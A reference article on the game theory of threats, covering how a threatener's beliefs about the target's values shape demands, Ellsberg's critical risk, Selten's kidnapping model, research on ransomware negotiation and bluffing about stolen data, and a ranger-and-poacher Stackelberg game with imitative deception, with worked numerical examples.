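# Threats and beliefs about the target's values: bluffing, pretence and detection

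## How a threat depends on what the threatener believes

A threat is a statement by one party, the threatener, that he will harm another, the target, unless the target does what he asks. A kidnapper who demands a ransom makes a threat, and so does a government that tells its neighbour to withdraw or face war. Threats have been a subject of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, since the 1950s. Much of the early work was about how a threatener gets a target to believe him. But a threatener must also choose what to threaten and how much to demand, and he can base these choices only on what he believes the target cares about. If that belief is false, he makes a different threat from the one he would make if he knew the truth, and a target who understands this has a reason to mislead him.

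### The parts of a threat

Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, groups threats with promises as conditional moves, which a party can use to deter (keep the other side from acting) or to compel (make it act). But a conditional refusal need not be a threat. Under the payoff criteria in *Extortion and trade negotiations*, giving in to a threat must leave the target worse off than if the threatener had done nothing, and carrying it out must leave the threatener worse off than letting the matter drop. A shopkeeper who keeps the bread until the customer pays does not meet the first criterion, because a customer who pays is better off than one who never came in.

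A threat depends mainly on three quantities: the harm to the target, the size of the demand, and the execution cost, which is what the threatener loses by carrying out the threat after a refusal. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of a woman who has a button that would destroy all of a man's $10,000 and cost her $500. She says she will press it unless he gives her $1,000.

The force of a threat depends on how much the target minds the harm, though dollars are a convenient unit for it. A utility function describes in numbers how much an agent values each outcome, including risky ones. The usual kind, named after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, values a gamble at the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. *Some introductory notes on game theory*, an appendix to a study of nuclear deterrence, explains that a lottery yielding utility u₁ with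 probability p and u₂ otherwise is therefore worth pu₁ + (1 − p)u₂. An agent knows its own utility function, but the other side usually does not. Game theorists call each utility function the agent may have a type. A shop owner whom a fire would ruin and one with full insurance are different types, though they look the same from the street.

Carrying out a threat leaves the threatener worse off, so he seems to have no reason to do it once the target has refused. The same appendix illustrates this problem with a game of massive retaliation. The Soviet Union decides whether to challenge the status quo, which is worth 0 to each side. If it does, the United States can submit, which gives −8 to the United States and 8 to the Soviet Union, or attack with nuclear weapons, which gives −10 to each. A Soviet leadership that expected the attack would not challenge the status quo. But once challenged,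 the United States would lose less by submitting, so the Soviet leadership has no reason to expect an attack.

In a 1959 lecture, later published by RAND as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the economist Daniel Ellsberg (1968) argued that threats are inherently implausible and named four ways around this. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses by backing down, leave the target unsure which action would be rational for the threatener, or appear irrational (or, like Hitler, be irrational). Binding oneself is the plainest case of a commitment, which limits one's own later conduct in a way that the other side can observe and rely on. A bluff is a threat that the threatener would not, or could not, carry out.

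### Three beliefs

A threatener chooses what to demand based on beliefs about the target's values. The target then decides whether to give in based on whether she believes the threatener will carry out the threat. Each side also has beliefs about what the other believes. Most confusion about deceiving a threatener comes from failing to distinguish these beliefs.

Baumann writes in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that a threat depends on what the threatener thinks the target's utility function is, so someone who wrongly believes that the target cares about an object will still threaten it. Ellsberg (1960) had addressed the problem much earlier in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*. He set out the American and Soviet choices between waiting and launching a nuclear attack, and treated the Soviet utilities as American estimates, which nobody held with perfect confidence. He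 listed critical mistakes in those estimates among the reasons deterrence might fail even when the estimated utilities implied that it should hold.

Two sides' beliefs about each other's beliefs can reinforce one another. The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether each side's fear of what the other fears could multiply a small initial probability of attack into a larger one, even between rational players. Extortion also depends on what each side expects of the other. A threatener who predicts a refusal will not bother to threaten, and a target who predicts that the threat will be carried out is more inclined to pay. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even for two agents who can simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee a firm refusal and give up, or the target might foresee a firm commitment and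 pay. If the target means to mislead the threatener, the signs she gives will no longer convince him once he suspects that she is putting on an act for him.

### Critical risk

The target's belief about execution has an exact threshold. Suppose that the threat would do her harm h and that meeting the demand would cost her d. Paying costs d for certain. Refusing costs h with the probability q that the threatener goes through with it, and nothing otherwise, so on average it costs qh. She does better to pay when qh is greater than d, that is, when

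q > d/h.

With h = 100 and d = 60, the threshold is 0.6, so the target gives in if they put the probability that the threat will be carried out above 0.6 and refuses if they put it below.

Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk and used it throughout his 1959 lectures, the first of which was *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*. In *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, which retells the lectures, the mathematician Bill Casselman sets the damage from successful resistance at 0, from complying at 20 and from punishment at 100, which gives a critical risk of 1/5. In Ellsberg's nuclear version, which has the same form, the critical risk is the probability of an American first strike at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between striking and waiting. It equals what they would lose for certain by striking, compared with peace, divided by what they would lose if they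 waited and the United States struck.

A weak threat can succeed when the ratio is small. Ellsberg's opening case was a "little old lady" who in December 1958 passed a note to a New York bank teller, claiming that the glass on his ledge held acid and that she would throw it at him. He gave her $3,420. The economist Tim Harford remarks in InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013) that throwing the acid would have earned her only a longer sentence. When police arrested her on a second robbery, her glass held tap water. The teller could not know whether she was bluffing, but the money was the bank's, so he lost almost nothing by complying. With d near zero, even a slight chance that she would carry out the threat was enough to persuade him. Harford adds that banks then began to install locks and alarms that their staff could not override.

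For most targets, paying costs more than the sum demanded, because it invites other threateners. In the button example, a demand of $1,000 against a harm of $10,000 gives a critical risk of 0.1. If the man expects paying to bring later demands worth another $3,000, his d is $4,000 and the critical risk is 0.4. A threatener who considers only his own demand will then overestimate how readily the target pays.

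### A worked example

The following example, original to this reference, connects the threatener's belief about the target's values to the target's decision. Bob threatens Alice and has committed himself to carrying out the threat if she refuses his demand, which she knows. He would lose 10 by carrying it out. He doesn't know whether the harm to Alice would be 100 or 20, and he assigns probability p to 100. Harm is measured by the most Alice would pay to avoid it, in the same units as Bob's gains and losses. Since Alice is certain that Bob would carry out the threat, she pays whenever the demand is less than the harm, and we assume that she also pays when the two are equal.

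Only two demands are worth Bob's while. Anything between 20 and 100 meets a refusal from the Alice whose harm is 20 and collects less than it might from the Alice whose harm is 100. Anything below 20 gives money away, and above 100 nobody pays. If he demands 100 he receives it with probability p, and with probability 1 − p he meets a refusal and bears the execution cost:

100p − 10(1 − p) = 110p − 10.

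If Bob demands 20, he receives 20 whichever type Alice is. So he demands 100 when 110p − 10 exceeds 20, which happens when p exceeds 3/11, or about 0.27. He may therefore demand 100 even if he thinks Alice probably doesn't care a great deal, because the larger demand brings in five times as much if she gives in and he loses only 10 if she refuses.

| | Alice's harm is 100 | Alice's harm is 20 |
|---|---|---|
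| **Bob demands 100** | She pays: Alice −100, Bob +100 | She refuses and Bob executes: Alice −20, Bob −10 |
| **Bob demands 20** | She pays: Alice −20, Bob +20 | She pays: Alice −20, Bob +20 |

Now let Bob be wrong. Suppose that Alice's harm is 20 while he puts p at 0.5. He expects 45 from the larger demand and makes it, and Alice refuses, since she will not pay 100 to avoid a loss of 20. Bob's commitment then binds him. He loses 10, she loses 20, and any payment between 0 and 20 would have suited both of them better. (Alice is no worse off than she would be with a Bob who knew the truth, because he would have taken the full 20 from her. That is peculiar to a threatener who leaves her no share at all.)

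Suppose instead that her harm is 100 and that Bob puts p at 0.1. He now expects an average of only 1 from the larger demand, so he asks for 20. Alice avoids a harm of 100 by giving him 20, so his mistake saves her 80. A target therefore gains by seeming to care less than she does, provided that the threatener believes it. The gain comes all at once, when his estimate falls low enough for him to switch to the smaller demand. Lowering Bob's estimate from 0.9 to 0.3 saves Alice nothing, but lowering it further to 0.25 saves her the whole 80.

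Alice cannot convince Bob that the threat would do her little harm just by saying so. She would say it whether her harm was 20 or 100, truthfully in the first case and falsely in the second, so the statement gives Bob no reason to change p. He does have good reason to find out her type. If he could learn it before naming a sum, he would collect 100p + 20(1 − p) on average. At p = 3/11 that is about 41.8, compared with the 20 he gets without knowing, so the information is worth nearly 22 to him. It is worth less when he is already fairly sure either way.

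The higher the execution cost, the surer Bob must be. If the cost is c instead of 10, the threshold is (20 + c)/(100 + c), which reaches 0.6 when c is 100. A target can raise c by credibly promising to retaliate. In the button example, *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the man his own button, which would destroy $2,000 of the woman's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to use it in retaliation, her execution cost is effectively $2,500 instead of $500, but the harm to him also grows to $11,000.

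Bob's safe demand of 20 works however much carrying out the threat would hurt him, because every type of Alice pays and he never has to act. This helps reconcile two claims that seem to conflict. *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists, as one condition for workable extortion, that the threat hurts the target much more than the threatener. Slantchev rejects the common argument that a credible threat must hurt the opponent more than the one who executes it. Slantchev is right when the threatener is firmly committed and the target is sure to accept the demand. The relative harm to each side starts to matter when the threatener is unsure of the target's values, because the target will then refuse some of his demands and he will have to carry out threats that hurt him too.

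Doubt about execution changes the amounts more than the reasoning. If Bob had bound himself to act with a probability of only 0.6, and Alice knew it, the most she would pay would fall to 60 or to 12. His expected execution cost would fall in the same proportion, so the threshold would stay at 3/11. A bluffer would make the larger demand on weaker evidence than a threatener who meant it. If Bob had no intention of acting, but Alice was certain that he would, a refusal would lose him nothing, and he would make the larger demand at any p above 1/5.

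### How much something matters, and which thing

In the example, Bob has already chosen what to threaten, so Alice can mislead him only about how much it matters to her, as a firm might by telling extortionists that the files they stole are of little value. She might also mislead him about which thing matters. Suppose she has a violin worth 100 to her and a boat worth 20, and Bob wrongly believes the boat is what she values most. He threatens to sink it unless she pays 100. She refuses, and he sinks the boat at a cost of 10 to himself. Alice loses 20, whereas a better-informed Bob would have threatened the violin and taken 100.

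Alice saves 80, the same amount she saved by seeming to care less. Understating how much something matters to her lowers Bob's demand, and she pays it. Here she has instead misled him about which thing matters, so he threatens a different object and carries out the threat against something she minds losing less. Baumann's surrogate goal is the extreme case of redirecting a threat in this way. It is an added goal that is harmless if violated and is meant to draw threats away from what the agent originally cared about. With such a goal, the boat would be worth nothing to Alice apart from the goal she had added. If she only pretended to have the goal, Bob might see through the pretence and threaten the violin after all.

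## Ransom demands for hostages and for data

A kidnapper who holds a hostage no longer has to choose what to threaten, but he still has to guess how much the family would pay to get the hostage back. The family wants him to guess low. Criminals who lock up or steal a company's data have to make a similar guess about what the company would pay. A classic model of ransom assumes that the kidnapper already knows how much the family would pay.

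### Selten's kidnapping game

The economist Reinhard Selten (1976), in *A simple game model of kidnapping*, treated ransom as a game between a kidnapper and the hostage's family.

1. The kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage. If he doesn't, the game ends.
2. If he does, he hides the hostage and demands a ransom D.
3. The family offers an amount C, which can be anything from nothing to D.
4. The kidnapper either takes C and releases the hostage, or kills the hostage.
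5. The police catch him with probability q, whichever he has done.

Killing the hostage gains the kidnapper nothing, so a family that expected him to act in his own interest would offer nothing. Selten therefore assumed that a kidnapper who finds the offer too low may kill against his own interest, as an angry man might. The probability that he does so is

α = a(1 − C/D),

where a is a number between 0 and 1. It falls to 0 if the family offers the whole ransom and reaches a if it offers nothing. This is a version of Ellsberg's remedy for an implausible threat, a threatener who may be irrational.

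| Outcome | Kidnapper | Family |
|---|---|---|
| No kidnapping | 0 | 0 |
| Release, and the kidnapper escapes | C | −C |
| Release, and the police catch him | −X | 0 |
| Killing, and the kidnapper escapes | −Y | −W |
| Killing, and the police catch him | −Z | −W |

W is the family's loss from the hostage's death, expressed in money. X, Y and Z are the kidnapper's losses, and Z is at least as large as X. If the police catch the kidnapper after he releases the hostage, they return the ransom, so the family loses nothing.

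Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, set out the solution, which works back from the last decision. A kidnapper who keeps his temper always does better to release the hostage, since he then has a chance of keeping C and faces no heavier punishment. The family knows this, so it worries only about his temper. Its average loss is (1 − α)(1 − q)C + αW. A higher offer costs more if all goes well but makes a killing less likely, and the balance between the two leads the family to pay in full any demand up to

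D₁ = a/(1 + a) × W/(1 − q).

If the kidnapper asks for more than D₁, the family offers only part of it, and the offer shrinks as the demand grows. Once the demand reaches a/(1 − a) × W/(1 − q), the family offers nothing. The kidnapper therefore does best to demand D₁.

For example, if W is 900, a is 1/2 and q is 1/4, the family pays any demand up to 400. If the kidnapper demands 600, the family offers 300 and accepts a 1 in 4 chance that he kills the hostage. If he demands 1,200, it offers nothing, and the chance rises to 1 in 2. He therefore demands 400. If the family could only pay in full or refuse, its critical risk would be (1 − q)D/W and it would pay up to 600, so being able to offer part of the ransom saves it money.

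The demand is proportional to W, so a family that values the hostage twice as highly faces a demand twice as large. The demand also rises with q. If the police become better at catching kidnappers and q goes from 1/4 to 2/5, the family is more likely to get its money back, so it will pay more and the demand rises to 500. The kidnapper still takes 300 on average, so better policing deters him only by making the punishment X more likely. He goes ahead when aW/(1 + a) is greater than qX.

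All of this assumes that the kidnapper knows W, a and q. He can then demand the highest sum that the family will pay in full, so the family pays and nobody dies. The family would gain nothing by claiming to care less about the hostage, because the kidnapper already knows how much it cares.

Iqbal and his co-authors kept that assumption but dropped another, that the police are equally likely to catch a kidnapper who kills and one who doesn't. They wrote q₀ for the probability of capture after a release and q₁ for the probability after a killing. They also supposed that the family loses more if the killer stays free (W₁) than if the police catch him (W₂). The demand becomes

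a/(1 + a) × [(1 − q₁)W₁ + q₁W₂]/(1 − q₀).

A higher q₀ still raises the demand, but a higher q₁ lowers it, because a killing is a little less terrible for the family if the killer is more likely to face trial. (In one passage of the paper the demand rises with q₁, but in the formula and the closing discussion it falls.) With W₁ at 1,000, W₂ at 600 and both probabilities at 1/4, the demand is again 400, and raising q₁ to 1/2 lowers it to about 356. Either increase makes kidnapping less profitable, but Iqbal and colleagues conclude that the police should put their extra effort into catching kidnappers who kill. Even a calm kidnapper might prefer to kill if capture were more likely after a release than after a killing, as it might be when a freed hostage can identify the kidnapper.

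### When the kidnapper misjudges the family

Now suppose the kidnapper has to guess W, and the family's W is 900, as before. If he guesses right, he demands 400. The family has a 1 in 4 chance of getting the money back, so its average loss is 300.

If the kidnapper guesses 450, he demands 200. The family pays at once and loses 150 on average, half of what it would have lost had it not seemed to care half as much as it does. If he guesses 1,800, he demands 800. The family offers only 200, the chance that he kills the hostage is 3 in 8, and the family's average loss is about 431.

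Bob's overestimate of Alice in the earlier example did her no harm, because if he had known the truth, he would have taken everything she was willing to pay. Selten's kidnapper can't take that much from the family. Even when he is right about W, the family ends up much better off than if he had killed the hostage, and it loses part of that advantage when he overestimates what it will pay. Families therefore have a reason to correct an overestimate as well as to encourage an underestimate. Both efforts sound the same to the kidnapper, because in both cases relatives tell him that his price is too high.

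### Refusals declared in advance

A family has little time to persuade a kidnapper of anything, but a government can state its position before anyone takes a hostage. Several governments say that they never make concessions to hostage-takers. They are partly making a claim about their values, that they mind encouraging further kidnappings more than losing any particular hostage. In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) used a simple game to study when a government would want to bind itself in advance to refusing. They considered this choice together with how much to spend on making hostages harder to take.

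A calculation, which is not theirs, shows how the two choices are related. Suppose that a concession is worth 100 to the kidnappers and that a kidnapping that brings them nothing leaves them 20 worse off. They will attempt a kidnapping if they think the probability of a concession is above 1/6, so a government's promise not to concede won't deter them if they expect it to give way one time in five. If guards foil half of all attempts, and a foiled attempt also leaves the kidnappers 20 worse off, the threshold rises to 1/3. Spending on guards can therefore make up for some doubt about the government's resolve.

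Kidnappers have good reason to doubt a government's declaration that it will never pay a ransom. The declaration may prevent some kidnappings, but once someone has been taken hostage, the government has to weigh that citizen's life against the harm that a concession might do later, and it may well decide to pay. Kidnappers who foresee this will ignore the declaration. They may also look for hostages whose loss the government would find hardest to bear, such as children or well-known people. A declaration counts as a commitment only if something makes it hard to break, such as a law that ministers can't set aside or a reputation that they would be sorry to lose.

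Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tested whether concessions lead to more kidnappings. They studied incidents associated with three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. Their statistical model assumes that incidents occur at an average rate that can jump at particular dates, and estimates those dates from the data. They estimated that terrorists' negotiating successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more from 1978 to 2013.

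These figures point in the direction the theory predicts, but they don't establish that concessions caused the increase, because countries didn't make concessions at random. For example, a terrorist group that gains territory can hold hostages for longer, and so win more concessions, and can also take more hostages, even if the first ransom had no influence on later kidnappings.

Kidnappers may also want something other than the ransom. The opinion piece *Four Myths About Ransoms* argues that most terrorist groups take hostages mainly for intimidation and propaganda. It notes that the Islamic State made no ransom demands for 17 hostages in Syria until many months after capturing them. The group reportedly asked for 100 million euros for one of them, the American journalist James Foley, which the article takes as a sign that it had little interest in being paid. Refusing to pay would do little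 to deter such a group, and its demand is weak evidence of what it believes the target would give.

### How attackers price a company

Ransomware encrypts an organisation's files so that the organisation can't use them without a key that the criminals hold. Since about 2019, many criminal groups have also tried to copy the files and threatened to publish or sell them, a practice called double extortion. An organisation with good backups can restore its files without the key, but backups don't stop the criminals from publishing the copies.

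Until about 2016, most attackers asked every victim for a small fixed sum and made little effort to find out what each would pay. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025), in *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, cite a count of about $16 million in likely payments by 19,750 potential victims, or roughly $850 each. They also cite a professional negotiator's figures, in which the average payment rose from $6,000 in the third quarter of 2018 to $1.13 million in the second quarter of 2025. The methods of breaking in changed little over those years, but attackers now tend to ask a low fixed price of victims who seem to have little money and to open negotiations at a high price with those who seem rich.

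Revenue is the easiest guide to what a company might pay, and Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2023) report in *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* that attackers adjust their demands to it. The stolen files could reveal more, but Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright (2023) point out in *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware* that there may be millions of them, often in a foreign language, and that an outsider can't easily judge which are sensitive. An insurance policy is more useful because it shows how much the insurer has promised to cover.

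The 2025 study used records from the Dutch police and a firm that helps victims recover, covering 481 attacks on organisations from 2019 to 2022. Insured victims and those with higher revenue received smaller discounts, as one would expect if attackers knew these facts and used them. But revenue had no detectable effect on whether attackers were willing to negotiate. Meurs and colleagues suggest that attackers may not know a victim's revenue until the two sides start talking. Insured victims did not pay more often than others.

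Of the 481 organisations, 119 (24.7%) paid. The study also examined 237 negotiation transcripts in a public archive as it stood at the end of July 2025, of which 53 (22%) ended in payment. The second figure may understate how often ransomware victims in general pay, because the transcripts come from criminals' own leak sites, where groups expose victims who refuse.

Attackers learn more about a company by bargaining with it. In the transcripts, no company that stopped within ten messages received a discount, and none paid. When the two sides exchanged more than a hundred messages, 86% of the companies got a lower price, with a median discount of 66%, and nearly half of them paid. The longer exchanges may not have caused the lower prices, because a company that does not intend to pay has little reason to keep writing. In the Dutch records, however, negotiations that lasted more days were less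 likely to end in payment, perhaps because some companies were stalling or because the two sides were too far apart to agree.

The "paradox" of the title is that victims were more likely to pay after a high opening demand and a large discount than after a low fixed demand. Meurs and his co-authors explain this mainly by selection. Attackers negotiate with companies they think have money, and those that keep negotiating tend to have weak backups or professional help. The high opening demand may have made the final price look reasonable, but it did not make these companies willing to pay.

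### The attacker's bluff about copied data

A company under attack often can't tell whether anyone has copied its files, because its record of what left the network may be inadequate or the attackers may have deleted it. The attackers know whether they have the data, while the company knows how much damage publication would do, and each can try to exploit what the other doesn't know.

The researchers studied 452 Dutch attacks, most of them probably the same ones as in the later study. In half the cases they couldn't establish, even with hindsight, whether the attackers had copied data. The average opening demand was about €2.96 million when the attackers had copied data and €467,000 when they apparently had not. Negotiation reduced these averages to €1.77 million and €135,000. The gap can't all be due to the copied data, since attackers probably put more effort into large companies.

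Copying data seems to affect how much victims pay more than whether they pay. The 2023 deception study found that 37.5% of victims paid when the attackers had copied data and 28.9% when they hadn't, a statistically significant difference. But *Ransomware Economics*, a separate analysis of 429 attacks by some of the same researchers, found no significant effect on whether victims paid, although the victims who paid gave 5.5 times as much when the attackers had copied data. The regressions in the 2025 paper also found no effect on whether victims paid. The larger payments are enough to give attackers who have copied no data a reason to claim that they have.

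In one published chat, the ransomware group Akira first told a company that it was preparing a list of the files it had taken. When the company replied, Akira admitted that it had taken none and asked for $1 million for the decryption key alone. Other attackers keep up the claim and back it with a signal, usually a list of file names or a few sample files. An attacker who has the data can produce these easily, and one who doesn't may still manage it with more effort, since he has been inside the network.

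Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright based a game on this difference in cost. In their main example, a company without the decryption key loses 3 in recovery costs. Paying the ransom costs it 1 in legal fees and other burdens, on top of the ransom itself. Publication costs a company 2 if its data are ordinary and 4 if they are sensitive. Attackers copy the data in half of all attacks, and both sides know this rate. The attacker names one price, which the company accepts or refuses.

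A company that is certain the attackers copied nothing will pay up to 3 − 1 = 2 for the key. If it is certain that they have its data, it will pay up to 4 when the data are ordinary and 6 when they are sensitive. If it knows only that there is a one-half chance that they have its data, these limits fall to 3 and 4.

An attacker who can prove that he has the data can demand 4, which every company will pay, or 6, which only companies with sensitive data will pay. He prefers 6 if he thinks that more than two thirds of companies have sensitive data, so his demand jumps at that threshold, as in Bob's case. Below the threshold, a company that hides the fact that its data is sensitive pays 4 instead of 6. Above it, secrecy saves companies nothing, but attackers still lose money because they don't know which companies will refuse. At the threshold, not knowing the company's type reduces the attackers'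 average takings from 3.62 to 2.95, about 18%. In a second version of the example, the largest loss is 23%.

If more companies keep sensitive files out of reach, attackers expect less from each victim and are more likely to settle for the lower demand, which also benefits companies that took no precautions. Meurs and his co-authors conclude that companies left to themselves will spend too little on protection, and that this could justify government support.

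Whether the attacker without the data now bluffs depends on what it costs him to forge proof. The table gives three versions of the example in which attackers set a price that every company will accept.

| | Proof costs 0.1 with the data, 6 without | Proof costs 0.1 with the data, 0.9 without | Proof costs 5 with the data, 6 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who shows proof** | Only attackers with the data | All attackers | No attackers |
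| **Demand by an attacker with the data** | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **Demand by an attacker without it** | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Attackers' average takings** | 2.95 | 2.5 | 3 |

In the first version, a bluffer would have to spend 6 on forging proof to collect 4, so he admits that he has only the key to sell and asks for 2. Companies can therefore trust any proof they see. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, because the two kinds of attacker behave differently. In the second version, forging costs only 0.9. If all attackers show proof, a company learns nothing from it and will pay 3. The bluffer keeps 2.1, slightly more than the 2 he could get honestly. This is a pooling equilibrium, because both kinds of attacker do the same thing. In the third version, proof is too expensive for anyone, and companies pay 3 because they suspect that the attackers may have the data.

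Bluffing is profitable in the second version because forging costs less than s × T, where s is the share of attacks in which the criminals really copy the data and T is the damage that publication would do. Here s × T = 1/2 × 2 = 1. A bluffer therefore depends on other attackers really copying the data, since companies would pay nothing extra for a claim that was usually false.

When forging costs between 1 and 2, neither pattern is stable. If companies trusted proof, attackers would start to forge it, and once companies allowed for forgeries, forging would no longer be worth the expense. Attackers would presumably bluff some of the time, but the paper leaves out equilibria in which they choose at random.

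Bluffing costs attackers who have the data more than it costs their victims. In the first two versions, a company with ordinary data loses 4 on average, including legal costs, although in the second it pays more than it needs to when the attacker has nothing and less when he has the data. An attacker with the data keeps 2.9 instead of 3.9, because the company is less sure that he has it. Better monitoring, which makes proof harder to forge, can therefore help criminals by making honest claims believable. A rule that made paying more expensive would not help companies much either, because if the legal costs rose from 1 to 2, attackers would have to lower every demand by 1 and the company's total loss would stay the same.

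Showing proof has another disadvantage for the attacker, because the company learns what he has. *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* describes two companies that received lists of their stolen files. One saw that the files included customers' data and paid to prevent publication, though it had backups. The other decided from the list that the data didn't matter and refused to pay, and the criminals published the files.

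In four other cases the attackers claimed to have data but offered no proof, and the victims didn't believe them. Two paid anyway, because they couldn't restore their files from backups. None of the four victims' data appeared on a leak site, which suggests but doesn't prove that they were right. Police officers told the researchers that some groups publish only data from large organisations, to build a reputation for attacking important targets.

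The researchers also chose values meant to resemble real attacks, with data copied in 60% of them and the costs of proof low compared with the other sums. On these assumptions, they expect criminals to claim that they have copied data whether or not they have. Copying the data doesn't raise the ransom in any one attack of this kind, because companies can't tell whether it was copied. But a group that usually copies data gets a reputation for it, and later victims will then pay more. One recovery firm found no trace of copying in an attack but warned its client that the group was well known for it.

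These predictions assume that both sides know how often attackers succeed and what proof costs them. The researchers acknowledge that ransomware changes too quickly for this assumption to be safe. The numbers show how incentives to bluff arise but are a poor guide to how often criminals bluff.

### Unwilling or unable to pay

In both models, families and companies can pay whatever they are willing to pay. In practice, a family may value the hostage above everything it owns and still have little money. A target's willingness to pay depends on how much the threatened harm matters to it, while its ability to pay depends on what it owns or can borrow. A target can misstate either, so a kidnapper who is told that his price is too high has to work out whether the claim is about willingness or ability.

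Suppose the family in the hostage example, for which W is 900, has only 200. A kidnapper who knew this would demand 200 and get it. A kidnapper who thinks the family is rich demands 400. The family offers all it has, and he kills the hostage with probability 1/4. Iqbal and colleagues suggest that this kind of belief could explain the irrational killings in Selten's model, because a kidnapper who thinks a family can pay but won't may react violently.

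A rich family can also claim to be poor. If the kidnapper believes it, the ransom falls from 400 to 200. If he doesn't, the family can keep offering only 200, but its average loss is then 337.5, compared with 300 if it pays the 400. It does better to pay, and the kidnapper can foresee that it will. The rich family is in the same position as the government that declared it would never pay. A poor family has no choice but to hold out, which could convince the kidnapper that it is telling the truth but puts the hostage's life at risk.

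Governments can directly limit a family's ability to pay a ransom, for instance by freezing the bank accounts of a hostage's relatives. Vannini, Detotto and McCannon (2015), in *Ransom Kidnapping*, observe that this makes kidnapping less frequent but may lead to more deaths and longer captivity. A kidnapper who knows that the family has no money has less reason to take a hostage. If he has already taken one, he may hold out for money that the family can't raise.

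Companies find it harder than families to claim that they can't pay, because many publish their accounts. In the Akira negotiation, the company referred the attackers to its financial records when it asked for a lower price. Backups reduce a company's willingness to pay but not its ability. In the Dutch records, companies with fully recoverable backups were much less likely to negotiate or to pay. Insurance can increase both ability and willingness, because an insured company has more money available and is spending someone else's, like the teller who handed over the bank's cash.

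An attacker may also learn from a first payment and ask for more. At least 9 of the 119 paying organisations in the 2025 study faced further demands. One of them, with annual revenue of between €100 million and €1 billion and no backups, paid €10,000. (The researchers altered such sums slightly to protect the victims.) The attackers then claimed that this covered only one server and demanded about €1.3 million for the rest. The company refused, although recovery cost it between €2.5 million and €3.5 million. It could probably have afforded the ransom, but after the first payment it had little reason to believe that a second would get its files back.

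## A poacher who imitates another type

Ransomware gangs learn what a company will pay partly from the way it bargains. Faking conduct can be more convincing than making a false statement, but the target has to give something up to do it. If a target consistently acts as a person with different values would, the threatener will work out the best way to treat that person and then treat the target that way. Since 2019, computer scientists have studied this kind of imitation, mostly in games between a guard and an intruder.

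### Leaders and followers

In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, and the other (the follower) observes it and responds. The leader may commit to probabilities. For example, a ranger who can patrol only one of two areas each day might commit to patrolling the first with probability 3/4. A poacher then knows the odds but not where she will be today. He chooses his best response, the action that gives him the highest utility at those odds.

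A leader who knows the follower's utility function can predict his response to every commitment and pick the commitment that suits her best. If two responses are equally good for the follower, theorists usually assume that he chooses the one she prefers, since she can make it slightly better for him with a tiny change in the probabilities she commits to. They call the resulting commitment and response a strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

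In the earlier example, Bob was the leader because he committed himself to harming Alice if she refused to pay, and she then chose whether to pay. In this section's main example, the leader is a ranger, whose patrols threaten poachers with capture. Los Angeles airport and the US Federal Air Marshal Service are among the organizations that have used scheduling systems based on games of this kind.

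When the leader doesn't know the follower's utility function, she can try various commitments and see how he responds. Several research groups designed efficient algorithms for this, all assuming that the follower would respond honestly. In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a follower who knows he is being studied may do better by responding as a different type would.

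### Two areas and two types of poacher

In their example, a ranger can patrol one of two conservation areas and a poacher raids one of them. Black-market prices vary over the year, so the poacher may be type A, for whom a successful raid on area 1 is worth a lot, or type B, who values the areas equally. The ranger thinks the two types are equally likely.

| | Poacher raids area 1 | Poacher raids area 2 |
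|---|---|---|
| **Ranger patrols area 1** | Ranger 1, type A −1, type B −1 | Ranger −1, type A 1/3, type B 1 |
| **Ranger patrols area 2** | Ranger −1, type A 3, type B 1 | Ranger 0.99, type A −1, type B −1 |

If the ranger patrols area 1 with probability x, type A expects 3 − 4x from raiding area 1 and 4x/3 − 1 from raiding area 2. Both equal 0 when x is 3/4. The ranger prefers him to raid area 1, where she is more likely to catch him, and 3/4 is the highest x at which he doesn't prefer area 2. So against a known type A she patrols the areas with probabilities (3/4, 1/4), he raids area 1, and she gets 1/2 while he gets 0.

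Type B expects 1 − 2x from area 1 and 2x − 1 from area 2. The ranger patrols (1/2, 1/2) against him, he raids area 1, and both get 0.

The ranger could find out which type she faces by patrolling (3/5, 2/5) for a while, since an honest type A would raid area 1 and an honest type B area 2. But a type-A poacher who understands the test will raid area 2. During the test this costs him 0.8 a day, because he gets −0.2 instead of 0.6. The ranger concludes that he is type B and settles on (1/2, 1/2). He then raids area 1, as type B would, and gets

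1/2 × (−1) + 1/2 × 3 = 1

a day for as long as the arrangement lasts. An honest type A would get 0. Type B has no reason to imitate type A, since raiding area 1 under the (3/4, 1/4) patrol would give him −1/2.

The ranger now gets 0 from both types, while honest poachers would have given her an average of 1/4. She can't detect the deception from the poacher's behaviour, because he does exactly what a real type B would do.

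### The ranger's counter-policy

The ranger does better if she decides in advance how she will act on whatever she learns, and tells the poachers. Gan and colleagues call this plan a policy. The best policy here keeps the patrol she would use against each type if he were honest, but makes type B raid area 2. Type B doesn't mind which area he raids, so she need only patrol area 1 slightly more often than area 2.

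A type-A poacher who imitates type B must now raid area 2 as well, which gives him 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × (−1) = −1/3. He does better to behave honestly and take 0. The policy costs the ranger a little when she meets a real type B, since she gets 1/2 × (−1) + 1/2 × 0.99 = −0.005 instead of 0. On average she gets

1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × (−0.005) = 1/4 − 1/400.

| | Type A gets | Ranger gets from type A | Ranger gets from type B | Ranger's average |
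|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both types honest** | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Type A imitates type B** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
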